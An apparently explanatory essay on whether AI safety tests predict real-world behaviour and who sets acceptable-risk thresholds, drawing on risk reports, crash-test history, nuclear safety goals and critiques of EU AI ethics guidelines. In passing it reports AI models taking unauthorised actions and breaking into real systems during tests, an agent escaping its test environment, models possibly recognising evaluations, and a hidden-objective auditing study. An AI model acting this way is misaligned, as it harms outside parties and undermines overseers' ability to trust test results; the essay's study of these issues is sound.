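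Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs of the AI Security Institute's hacking test that led to attacks on real people. Newer models behaved better. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement should carry over to ordinary tasks if it came from training, but it may disappear there if the models only noticed the test.

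The 21% rate for Mythos 5 also does not predict what customers will see. With only 43 runs, that result is compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 35%. The institute also gave the model internet access and a hacking task, with the usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off.

A test can cause real harm even when the model has been told that it is in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during evaluations. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

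### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies now combine many tests into an overall judgement of risk, and outside experts have begun to check those judgements. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that its models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Its argument resembles a safety case and includes the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

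Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

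The doubt about detection matters because an assessment is informative only if its result would have been different for a more dangerous model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and that an assessor calls 95% of harmless models low-risk. If the assessor also calls 60% of dangerous models low-risk, a low-risk verdict reduces the chance of danger only from 10% to about 7%. If the assessor misses just 5% of dangerous models, the same verdict reduces it to about 0.6%. Readers of a risk report see the verdict but usually can't tell how often the assessor misses dangerous models.

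Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem. Its report lists as limitations that models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their review is an expert judgement of that report's evidence rather than a new measurement. They describe the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

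Its main reason for reassurance also depends on tests that are reaching their limits. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. The model solved some that no earlier public model had, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

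Another METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more internal data. It agreed that catastrophic risk was low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An argument that a system is safe because it isn't capable enough can become false at the next release, so it needs a test that would detect the change.

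### Where tests have predicted results on the road

Engineers can point to cars, for which researchers have compared test results with accidents for decades. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, drives new cars at 40 miles an hour into a barrier that covers 40% of the front. It later compared the cars' ratings with deaths on real roads. In frontal crashes, drivers of cars with the top rating, "good", were 46% less likely to die than drivers of cars with the lowest, "poor". In crashes on the driver's side, drivers of cars rated "good" in the institute's side-impact test were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated "poor".

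Carmakers in the same programme also did what Anthropic's researchers did with the dilemmas. In 2012 the institute added a crash test of only the outer quarter of the front, on the driver's side, and manufacturers strengthened their cars to pass it. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had a "good" rating on the driver's side. Only one performed well enough for the same rating. The institute then began to rate the passenger's side as well. Its tests have stayed useful partly because it keeps checking whether the results hold in crashes that manufacturers don't expect it to test.

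Self-driving cars are closer to AI agents, since their behaviour comes from software that learned from data. In 2021 Waymo engineers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had set off the collision, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. By January 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company's researchers calculated that the cars had been in 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same places.

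This is probably the best evidence that tests of a learned system can predict how it performs in use. The simulation came first, and its result agreed in direction with the later one, which is based on crashes that other people could also count. But the simulation didn't forecast a crash rate, Waymo changed its software between the two studies, and its own staff did both.

Disengagements, when a car leaves autonomous mode, have a poorer record of predicting behaviour in use. In the California data that Pan and colleagues analysed, Cruise had the second-lowest disengagement rate and was improving. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over, and California suspended the company's driverless permits. A single accident can't show that a rate is wrong, but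 a count of disengagements doesn't measure what a car does after a collision.

Test results are easier to compare with behaviour in use for cars than for chatbots and agents, because the physics of a collision doesn't change from one model year to the next, police and insurers record serious crashes, and people know roughly how many miles cars drive. The comparison is almost as easy for the refund agent if the shop logs every message and keeps backups, but it is much harder for a general assistant that millions of people use for private purposes.

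### A study that would settle the matter

Researchers could find out whether test results predict behaviour in a particular use by treating the scores as forecasts and checking them. To study AI agents that handle refunds, for example, they would recruit about 30 shops, each using a different agent. That would give them an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.5 between predicted and actual failure rates. Before launch, they would run the tests, publish a predicted failure rate for each agent, and freeze its software. After launch, reviewers who don't know the predictions would count wrong refunds, wrong refusals and lost records per 10,000 messages.

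Shops would normally reject agents with poor scores, so the agents in use would have similar scores. Even a good test would then seem to predict little. The researchers should therefore include low-scoring agents and have a clerk approve those agents' decisions before they affect customers.

Counting failures accurately is hard. When Anthropic searched for evaluations in which its models had broken into real systems, its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. It later searched about 481 million and had a model review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Automated reviewers also raise false alarms. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* used them on 50,000 real user prompts and warns that many of the cases they flagged were probably mistakes. For example, if five of 50,000 conversations contain a real failure and the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of the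 rest, it will raise about 500 false alarms.

To estimate how many failures reviewers miss, researchers can plant some and count how many the reviewers find. If the reviewers find 80 of 100 planted failures, the researchers can multiply the number of real failures found by 1.25 to estimate the total. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* applies the same idea to whole models. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who didn't know what it was, to investigate. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could converse with the model but not inspect its internal workings or training data, did not.

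The safety test would also have to predict behaviour better than simpler forecasts, such as those based on a general capability score or the failure rate of the agent's previous version. Otherwise, as with TruthfulQA, the test might predict correctly without adding any information to those forecasts. The researchers should also have each agent handle real messages that look exactly like the test messages. If an agent behaved very differently on the two sets, that would suggest it recognises tests.

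Finally, they would publish the test, let the suppliers train new versions of their agents, and repeat the whole study a year later. If the scores still predict failures, engineers can rely on that test for that use with some confidence. If not, the social scientists are right that someone has to show each time that the scores predict failures.

The number of messages researchers need depends on how rare the failures are. To have an 80% chance of telling an agent that gets one refund in 200 wrong from one that gets one in 400 wrong, they need about 9,100 messages for each agent, or five days of the shop's traffic. If the failures are lost records, at rates of one in 10,000 and one in 20,000, they need about 460,000 messages for each, or 230 days. Researchers can't count catastrophes that have never happened. They could check whether tests predict near misses, such as an agent that tries to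 get round its monitoring and fails, but they would still have to assume that systems with fewer near misses also cause fewer catastrophes.

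## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Suppose the study of 30 shops succeeds, and the owner learns that the refund agent will wrongly delete about one record a year. Someone still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. For the most capable AI models, the companies that build them mostly make that decision themselves. Nuclear engineers faced the same decision decades ago, and critics of the AI companies now cite the engineers' answer as an example to follow.

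### Starr's comparison with everyday risks

Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian reactors, started from the risks that people already live with. He would estimate the chance that a technology kills a given person in a year, then compare it with the chance of dying from ordinary causes. Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, proposed a ceiling of about 1 in 10,000 deaths per person per year, the level of the everyday risks that people normally accept. American roads kill people at roughly that rate. For designers he proposed a much stricter target of 1 in 100 million, about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone. (The paper's abstract also gives this target as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but 1 in 100 million is 0.01.)

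In a town of 100,000 people, the ceiling would allow ten deaths a year and the target one death in 1,000 years. Starr wanted a gap this wide because engineers could only calculate a reactor's risk from its design, and the calculation might be badly wrong. A designer who aims for the target can underestimate the risk by a factor of 10,000 before the plant breaches the ceiling. Starr also wanted the people who live near a plant to receive benefits for bearing most of the risk, and he wanted these benefits treated as an operating cost of the plant.

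The comparison assumes that people accept the risks they live with, but many people drive because they have no bus. Starr himself estimated in 1969 that people tolerate about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them. The result of the comparison therefore depends heavily on which everyday risk one picks. Risks also add up, so ten technologies that each reach the ceiling would together kill 1 person in 1,000 every year.

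Organisations that set such limits have chosen very different ones. Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* lists an individual's tolerable risk of death per year as 1 in 1,000 at Ontario Power Generation, 1 in 10,000 for large industrial plants in Britain, and 1 in a million for new facilities in the Netherlands. People can use Starr's method to see what risk they would be accepting, but they still have to decide whether to accept it.

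### Individual risk, societal risk and reasonable cost

Engineers usually define individual risk as the chance that a particular person dies in a year, and societal risk as the chance of an event that kills many people. Suppose 1,000 people live beside a chemical plant. With one design, small accidents kill one neighbour every ten years on average. With another, a single explosion kills all 1,000 once in 10,000 years on average. Each neighbour faces a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year in both cases, and the average number of deaths is the same. Both designs would therefore pass or both would fail any limit on individual risk, even though only the second could kill everyone at once.

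Starr distinguished between an individual and a societal scale for adding up harm. On the individual scale, each further day of a person's disability counts for more than the last, so disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. He thought autocracies and armies rely too much on the societal scale, while democracies mix the two.

American regulators considered both kinds of risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes a trial scheme that the commission's advisory committee proposed in 1980. The scheme limited the risk to individuals, total deaths, and how often dangerous conditions could arise inside a reactor, with a goal of less than one large-scale fuel melt per 10,000 reactor-years. The committee also gave disasters extra weight, using a "risk aversion" coefficient of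 1.2. Applied as an exponent, this makes one accident that kills 1,000 people count as much as 1,000^1.2, or about 4,000, accidents that each kill one person.

Under the British rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", operators have to keep reducing a risk even when it is below the tolerable limit, until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. At the refund shop, wrong deletions were expected to cause about 2,200 dollars of harm a year, so Learned Hand's test would let the owner refuse a check that costs 3,000. Under the stricter British rule, the owner would probably have to buy it. The American committee proposed a similar rule with set dollar amounts. A plant would spend up to 5 million dollars to prevent one early death and up to 1 million to prevent one delayed death from cancer.

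### The charge that developers took over a public decision

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued in April 2025 that AI developers have kept the language of this tradition but dropped its thresholds. Their argument depends on the difference between a society's risk tolerance and the risk threshold, the level above which somebody must act. The threshold follows from the tolerance, and the tolerance expresses public values, on which engineers have no special authority. Starr held that technologists in a democracy should only measure the risk, and that it is a sign of autocracy when experts also decide whether to accept it.

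Khlaaf and Myers West find that no legislature, regulator or United Nations body has set a risk tolerance for AI. Companies and AI safety organisations have set their own instead, and they describe their work using safety engineering terms but give those terms less demanding meanings.

| Term | Meaning in engineering or cybersecurity | Meaning among AI developers, according to Khlaaf and Myers West |
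|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeping a system from harming people, the environment or important assets, down to a tolerable risk | Steering a model toward human intentions, or keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading |
| Safety case | An argument that a system meets a threshold somebody has already set, for a stated use | A way to set targets, or support for a broad claim such as that a model won't cause a catastrophe |
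| Red-teaming | A staged attack that tests whether an organisation notices and responds | Probing a model for harmful outputs |

They argue that the change matters most when armed forces buy AI. An officer who must approve targeting software may see the words "safety case" and assume that somebody has shown the software's failure rate to be below a military limit. If nobody has, the officer approves a system with only a "veneer of safety", and the company has in effect decided how many deaths are tolerable.

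Developers often justify fast adoption by pointing to a race with China. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that Starr worked during a nuclear arms race, helped develop the bomb dropped on Hiroshima and supported its use, but still wanted society to set the risk thresholds. They also consider the race argument self-defeating, because a military that relies on commercial models gives its enemies new ways to attack, such as tampering with training data, and because weak military standards can later spread to policing or power grids. They want legislators, judges and civil society to decide how many deaths society will accept, and whose safety counts, before engineers test systems against those decisions.

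One of Khlaaf and Myers West's main examples is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, which provides for "a robustness target set based on a safety case". They object that this reverses the proper order, because a separate risk analysis should set the target and the safety case should then show that the system meets it. Otherwise the people who must meet the target also choose it. They add that the framework treats a safety case as something that reduces risk, whereas its purpose is to find hazards and show whether the measures against them are good enough. They also complain that such frameworks promise to avoid "large-scale catastrophe" without defining a catastrophe, giving a probability or involving the public in deciding how much risk is acceptable.

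The objection about the order seems right. In the refund agent's safety case, the limit of one lost record a year was based on the clerks' past performance and set before anyone tested the agent. But the history of nuclear power is more complicated than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. In 1954 Congress required "adequate protection" without defining it. Regulators then licensed reactors for two decades without calculating how much risk they were accepting, and had no method for doing so until 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission settled on final safety goals only in 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island. Industry bodies, including the Electric Power Research Institute, which Starr had founded, had submitted their own proposals. So private experts helped write the numbers for nuclear power too, but a public commission made the decision.

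### Why developers set thresholds on capability

Developers can answer that they have no accident record to calculate a rate from. Nobody has yet caused a pandemic with a model's help, and the models change every few months. By the rule of three, four years of chatbots without a catastrophe would show only, with 95% confidence, that the average rate is below about three catastrophes every four years.

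Developers set thresholds on what a model can do. A model that can't help a novice make a biological weapon won't contribute to that kind of disaster, however many people ask it to, and testers can check for the ability before anyone gets hurt. Regulators sometimes use similar thresholds. The European Union requires a safety report from chemical sites that hold at least a set tonnage of dangerous substances, without first requiring anyone to estimate the chance of an explosion.

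Nuclear engineers had few meltdowns to count either, but they could estimate the chance of one from the failure rates of pumps and valves. AI developers have no comparable parts with known failure rates. Model failures are correlated, and the chance of misuse depends on people who adapt to safeguards. It is therefore reasonable to test capability first.

Capability thresholds are less useful once a model has crossed one, because somebody must then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Suppose that 100 groups a year ask a company's model for help with a weapon, its safeguards stop 99% of them, and one in 1,000 of the groups it helps goes on to kill 10,000 people. On average, there would be one attack every 1,000 years, or ten deaths a year. Spread over 8 billion people, the risk is 1 in 800 million per person per year, well below even Starr's design target. A limit on individual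 risk would let the company release this model, so the public would also need a limit on societal risk. These numbers are invented, and a real company would have to guess most of its own.

### Which frameworks state a number

In October 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that companies set risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause if the safeguards for those thresholds weren't ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that company policies now commonly include a commitment to halt development in that situation.

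OpenAI has two such policies. One, the *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European law. It covers risks of severe harm, including incidents where a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars of damage. For cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, and loss of control, it sorts models into three tiers. A model reaches the second tier for weapons if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the third if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can make a biological threat by itself with the right equipment.

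OpenAI takes some precautions under its framework. It has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it, and it records why it considers a risk acceptable and when that reasoning might no longer hold. But it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment" and requires the remaining risk to be at "acceptable levels" without giving a probability.

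OpenAI's own safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), works in much the same way. OpenAI does not release a model with a "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and for a "Critical" capability it requires safeguards during development too. An internal group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them.

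The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, also lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commit to specifying their criteria for accepting a risk and to deciding by those criteria whether to proceed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose their own criteria but must set them in advance and in measurable terms, so that they can't relax them just before a release. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, companies must also leave a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that people might get around. The AI Act similarly leaves open what accuracy is "appropriate" for high-risk systems.

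In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on their most advanced models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new capabilities add complexity that makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

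| Document | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Starr (1981) | 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million | Acceptable deaths per person per year |
| *Frontier Governance Framework* | 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars | How large a harm counts as severe |
| *Managing frontier AI risk* | 35 seconds | How soon after an order OpenAI can halt a job's model output |
| EU code of practice | None | The company sets its own criteria |

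Of these, only Starr's figures measure how much risk is acceptable. The 50 deaths in OpenAI's framework define the harm to avoid, and a company could use the same definition whether it accepted a one-in-a-million or a one-in-ten chance of that harm.

### What evidence would oblige a company to stop

OpenAI's Astra model is a good test of the developers' approach. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* and that its new monitoring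 added about 20% to its computing costs. Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded that Astra had met the threshold. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the stronger safeguards the company prepared for the model's release.

Crossing the highest threshold therefore required OpenAI to add safeguards, as it had promised in its framework, but not to abandon the model. In September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models, and reported "a real competitive cost". But the company decided when the pauses began and when the safeguards were good enough to end them. A critic who still thought Astra too dangerous could not have cited any test result that would have forced OpenAI to withhold it.

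On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that they prove they have safeguards before each step up. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says such limits are meant to keep people in control. The leaders suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Perplexity is easy to measure, but it tracks general ability rather than danger. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the proposal doesn't state where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

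OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind, and it has asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements that depend on how capable an AI system is. Voluntary thresholds do little about companies whose own policies are weak. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

Khlaaf and Myers West have a clearer answer in principle. If a public body had set a maximum failure rate for targeting software, evidence of a higher rate would keep the software out of use. But they don't propose a figure for any use of AI, and they warn that agreeing on one can take decades. Their approach also assesses systems for a particular use, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before anyone had put the model to use. A regulator could treat testing as a use with its own limits,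 but it would have to set them before the test began.

Setting an exact number for acceptable risk may matter less than giving somebody the power to act on the evidence. In March 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered five American reactors to shut down because their designer had used a faulty method to calculate how an earthquake would strain the pipes. No pipe had broken, and the commission did not yet have numerical safety goals. It could act because the law required adequate protection and gave a public body the power to enforce it. In a weaker version for AI, a company would publish in advance what result would block a model's release, and let an outside assessor judge whether the model had produced it.

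### Average human performance as a threshold

For work that people already do, the most obvious threshold is how well they do it. Like Starr's method, this threshold starts from a risk that society already bears, and it doesn't require putting a price on a life. A stricter limit can also do harm. If human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city and self-driving cars would kill 80, keeping the cars off the road until they would kill only 10 would mean 20 more deaths a year in the meantime. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Parliament made the kind of public decision that Khlaaf and Myers West want, but it used a human baseline. That baseline is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk or while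 texting.

Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as the standard for safety-critical systems. They distinguish how well a system does its job from the harm it causes while trying to do it. Software that finds as many tumours as the average radiologist might still fail on every scan from a new machine, which no radiologist would do. They add that Starr and his successors never used human error as a benchmark, because no worker could do a reactor's job. They warn that misleading figures for human drivers have already been used to excuse unreliable self-driving cars.

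An average human error rate also doesn't show how many failures happen at once. Suppose 1,000 shops each lose two records a year through clerks' mistakes, affecting 2,000 customers at different times. The shops switch to the same refund agent, which makes no mistakes for ten years until a faulty update deletes ten records in every shop on one day. The agent has lost half as many records as the clerks would have over the decade, but 10,000 customers need help at once. The shops could probably cope with losing order histories. If hospitals lost prescriptions in the same way, many patients might die before anyone noticed the pattern.

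Human performance is most useful as a minimum standard for tasks where people's mistakes can be counted and the software's mistakes are unlikely to happen all at once. Where one fault can spread across many users, regulators also need a separate limit on how large a single failure can be. An AI that can search thousands of computer systems for flaws at the same time has no human equivalent to be compared with.

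## The objection that the principles are justified circularly

Limits on risk need a reason, and so does the demand that AI be safe or trustworthy. Officials and companies often cite the power of the technology as their reason. Critics object that this assumes what it should support. The text they read most closely is the 2019 *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, in which the European Commission's expert group introduces its ethical demands with the words "As with any powerful technology".

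### What the expert group wrote

The Commission set up the group in June 2018 in response to growing ethical questions about AI, according to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) by Smuha, who coordinated the group's work. The phrase about power comes from a passage that Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024) examine in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*. The group first calls it "imperative" to understand how best to support AI's development and use so that everyone can thrive and Europe can compete. It adds that AI, like any powerful technology, raises ethical challenges, such as its impact on people and society, its decision-making capabilities, and safety. It argues that if people are going to delegate more decisions to AI, they need to make sure that the systems are fair and respect values nobody should compromise, and that someone is accountable.

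The argument therefore depends less on AI's power than the phrase suggests when quoted alone. Power places AI among the technologies that raise ethical questions, but the demand for fairness and accountability rests on the delegation of decisions. A bank that lets software refuse mortgages has to answer for the refusals even if the software is simple. The reasoning about safety is weaker, because the group lists safety among the challenges and later among its requirements. This comes close to arguing that AI must be safe because it raises the question of safety.

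The group also had reasons that don't mention power. It based its principles on fundamental rights, such as human dignity, individual freedom, democracy and equality. It also wanted European producers to gain a competitive advantage from trustworthy products. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) is open about this economic motive and gives the aim as "to foster a climate most favourable to AI's beneficial innovation and uptake". The group changed several parts of the draft in the sixteen weeks before the final version.

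| | Draft, 18 December 2018 | Final version, 8 April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| What people need before they use AI | Trust | Trustworthiness |
| Components of trustworthy AI | Ethical purpose and technical robustness | Lawful, ethical and robust |
| Principles | Doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice, explicability | Autonomy, preventing harm, fairness, explicability |
| Number of requirements | Ten | Seven |

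The change in the first row matters most for the charge of circularity. The draft makes a psychological claim, that people won't use AI unless they trust it, and developers could win that trust with good advertising. The final version makes better sense as a moral condition, that people should not have to rely on AI until it deserves trust. As a description it would be false, because people use plenty of products that don't deserve their trust.

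### What counts as a circle

In the logician's sense, an argument is circular only if it relies on its own conclusion, directly or through one of its reasons. People also use the word "circular" for other things. One is a truism, which gives no information because it is true by the meaning of its words. Another is a feedback loop, which is a chain of causes rather than an argument, as when radio stations play a song because it is popular and it stays popular because they play it. A third is an argument with a gap, where the reason is true but doesn't lead to the conclusion.

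Critics of the principles make complaints of all these kinds, which are easy to confuse. None of the critics discussed here says outright that the principles rest on a circular argument. Stamboliev and Christiaens come closest, but they describe a paradox and an irony. The numbered arguments below are therefore reconstructions of reasoning that defenders of the principles might be using, and the critics' own claims often match only part of them.

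### "Powerful" as another word for "harmful"

The simplest suspicion is that "AI is powerful, so it must be safe" gives the same thought twice. Spelled out, the argument would be:

1. AI is powerful, meaning that it can do great harm.
2. If a technology can do great harm, people must make it safe, meaning that they must keep it from doing great harm.
3. Therefore, people must keep AI from doing great harm.

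The justification is not circular, because whether AI can do great harm is a question of fact that someone can investigate without first agreeing that anyone ought to do anything about it. The same argument works for a bottle of drain cleaner. A parent who didn't know what was in the bottle learns that it can do great harm, and so has a reason to lock the cupboard.

The second line is at fault because it is close to a truism. Almost everyone agrees that people should prevent great harm if they can, so anyone who accepts the first line will accept the conclusion without further argument. All the disagreement is about how much harm AI can do, and using the word "powerful" doesn't settle that.

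The official definition of safety strengthens the objection. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, a product is safe if it is free of risk that is not tolerable. "AI must be safe" then means that AI must not carry intolerable risks, which is equally true of any product. This conclusion holds whether or not AI is powerful, so the premise about power does not help justify it. That premise could support only a more specific demand, such as how low the risk must be or who has to prove it.

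The argument does become circular if someone defines power by the need for safety, as the refund agent's supplier did with "high-risk". European legislators avoided this in the AI Act by listing the uses that count as high-risk, such as credit scoring. A bank can therefore check whether its software scores credit without first deciding whether the software ought to be safe.

None of the critics discussed here makes this complaint about the word "powerful", so it is entirely a reconstruction. It would also be unfair to the expert group's draft, which calls AI "one of the most transformative forces of our time" and describes benefits before risks. If "powerful" means able to change a great deal for good or ill, the claim that a powerful technology needs special safeguards is not a truism.

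### Trust for the sake of adoption

Critics have much more to say about the link between trust and adoption. The suspected reasoning is that people should adopt AI because it is trustworthy, and that developers should make it trustworthy so that people will adopt it:

1. AI is trustworthy, or soon will be, because developers will do what they should.
2. People should adopt trustworthy technology.
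3. Therefore, people should adopt AI.
4. People will adopt AI only if it is trustworthy.
5. Therefore, developers should make AI trustworthy.

This argument is circular in the logician's sense unless someone adds another reason. Line 3, that people should adopt AI, rests on line 1. Line 1 assumes that developers have the duty in line 5, and the only reason for that duty is line 3.

A single independent reason is enough to keep the justification from being circular. Engineers make a bridge strong so that people will cross it, and people cross it partly because it is strong, but also because they want to get to the other side. The High-Level Expert Group on AI had similar independent reasons. In its draft, it expects AI to bring personalised medicine, better transport and help against climate change, so adoption has a purpose besides trust. Fundamental rights also give developers a reason to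 make AI trustworthy, even if doing so does not increase adoption.

One sentence in the draft looks circular, but it makes claims about causes that depend on each other, which isn't a logical error. The group writes that Europe "can only broadcast its ethical approach to AI when competitive at global level", and that an ethical approach is key to competing responsibly. Ethics and competitiveness thus need each other, much as a new restaurant needs customers to build a reputation and a reputation to attract customers.

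The group's independent reason for adoption is also weaker than it could be. The draft assumes that "on the whole, AI's benefits outweigh its risks", and its summary gives examples of benefits without comparing them with the risks. The opening pages therefore offer little to persuade a reader who doubts that assumption.

Stamboliev and Christiaens make half of this objection. They argue that the real goal of trustworthiness in the guidelines is AI innovation, and that industry therefore dominates a document meant to be about ethics. Their method comes from the political theorists Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe, who study how people with conflicting aims form a coalition around a word that each can interpret in their own way. Laclau called such a word an "empty signifier". For example, investors in energy-saving technology and activists who want a smaller economy can both campaign for "sustainability"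 as long as nobody defines it. Similarly, AI companies can read "trustworthy" as a call for robust technology, while ethicists read it as a call for moral limits.

On this account the vagueness is useful, because it brought lawyers, ethicists and companies to the same table. But Laclau also held that one member of a coalition always leads it. Stamboliev and Christiaens give three kinds of evidence that here the leader is industry:

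- **Ethics reacts to what companies build.** The group treats AI's spread as certain and asks how to limit the damage, which makes ethics a "fire extinguisher". In a companion document, it expects every second employee to need substantial retraining within four years and wants governments to help people adapt. It pays little attention to workers who might oppose the technology.
- **The group overlooks conflicts between ethics and profit.** Its only section on tensions is about ethical principles that clash with one another. When Amazon's software for screening job applications turned out to be biased against women, fairness conflicted with cheap screening, not with another ethical value.
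- **Companies assess themselves.** The assessment list asks what "you" did about "your data sets", which makes sense only to someone who runs an AI project. The in-house participants it names are departments such as management, human resources and quality assurance.

The group's later work fits the third point. The European Commission says that in July 2020, after a trial open to everyone, the group turned the list into a web-based self-assessment for developers and deployers. Smuha replies that the Commission had given the group no power to write binding rules, and Stamboliev and Christiaens accept this.

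The claim that industry dominates is harder to establish. Laclau's theory holds that every coalition has a leader, so a reader who applies it will always find one and need only decide which member it is. Stamboliev and Christiaens read the guidelines and the companion document closely, but other passages count against the claim. The draft describes AI as a means to well-being and "not an end in itself", calls for developers to build in the requirements from the earliest design phase, and lists areas where using AI may be wrong. European legislators have since banned some uses of AI, so the question of whether to build a system at all was not permanently settled.

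In 2024, researchers in ethics and medicine reported a similar pattern in eight guidelines on AI in healthcare. Two came from intergovernmental organisations and the rest from Britain, the United States, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. All eight presented AI as an agent of change in medicine. Only the longest, at 114 pages, clearly raised the question of whether to use AI at all, and it too described trust as a key to adoption. None was written for or with patients, and only one mentioned that a patient might choose a clinician instead of the AI.

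The researchers contrasted this with the rules for new drugs, where a manufacturer has to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. Even when regulators allow a patient to take an unproven drug, they want a large potential benefit and no good alternative. The AI guidelines relied mostly on what AI might do later, although few AI systems were in daily clinical use when the search for guidelines ended in August 2022. The sample is small and covers only documents in English, and other readers might interpret the sentences differently.

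These researchers did not allege circular reasoning, and what they found isn't circular. If AI will spread through medicine whatever anyone does, then nobody needs a reason to adopt it, and principles are just a way to limit the damage. But that argument doesn't address whether hospitals should adopt AI in the first place.

A more serious problem than circularity is that treating trustworthiness as a means to adoption justifies only as much of it as customers notice. Suppose the refund agent turns away some customers who are owed money, and most of them never find out. Fixing the agent would cost the supplier money and win no new users, so a supplier who cared only about adoption wouldn't do it. The expert group's appeal to rights covers this case, because the customers have been denied money that was theirs, whether or not they know it.

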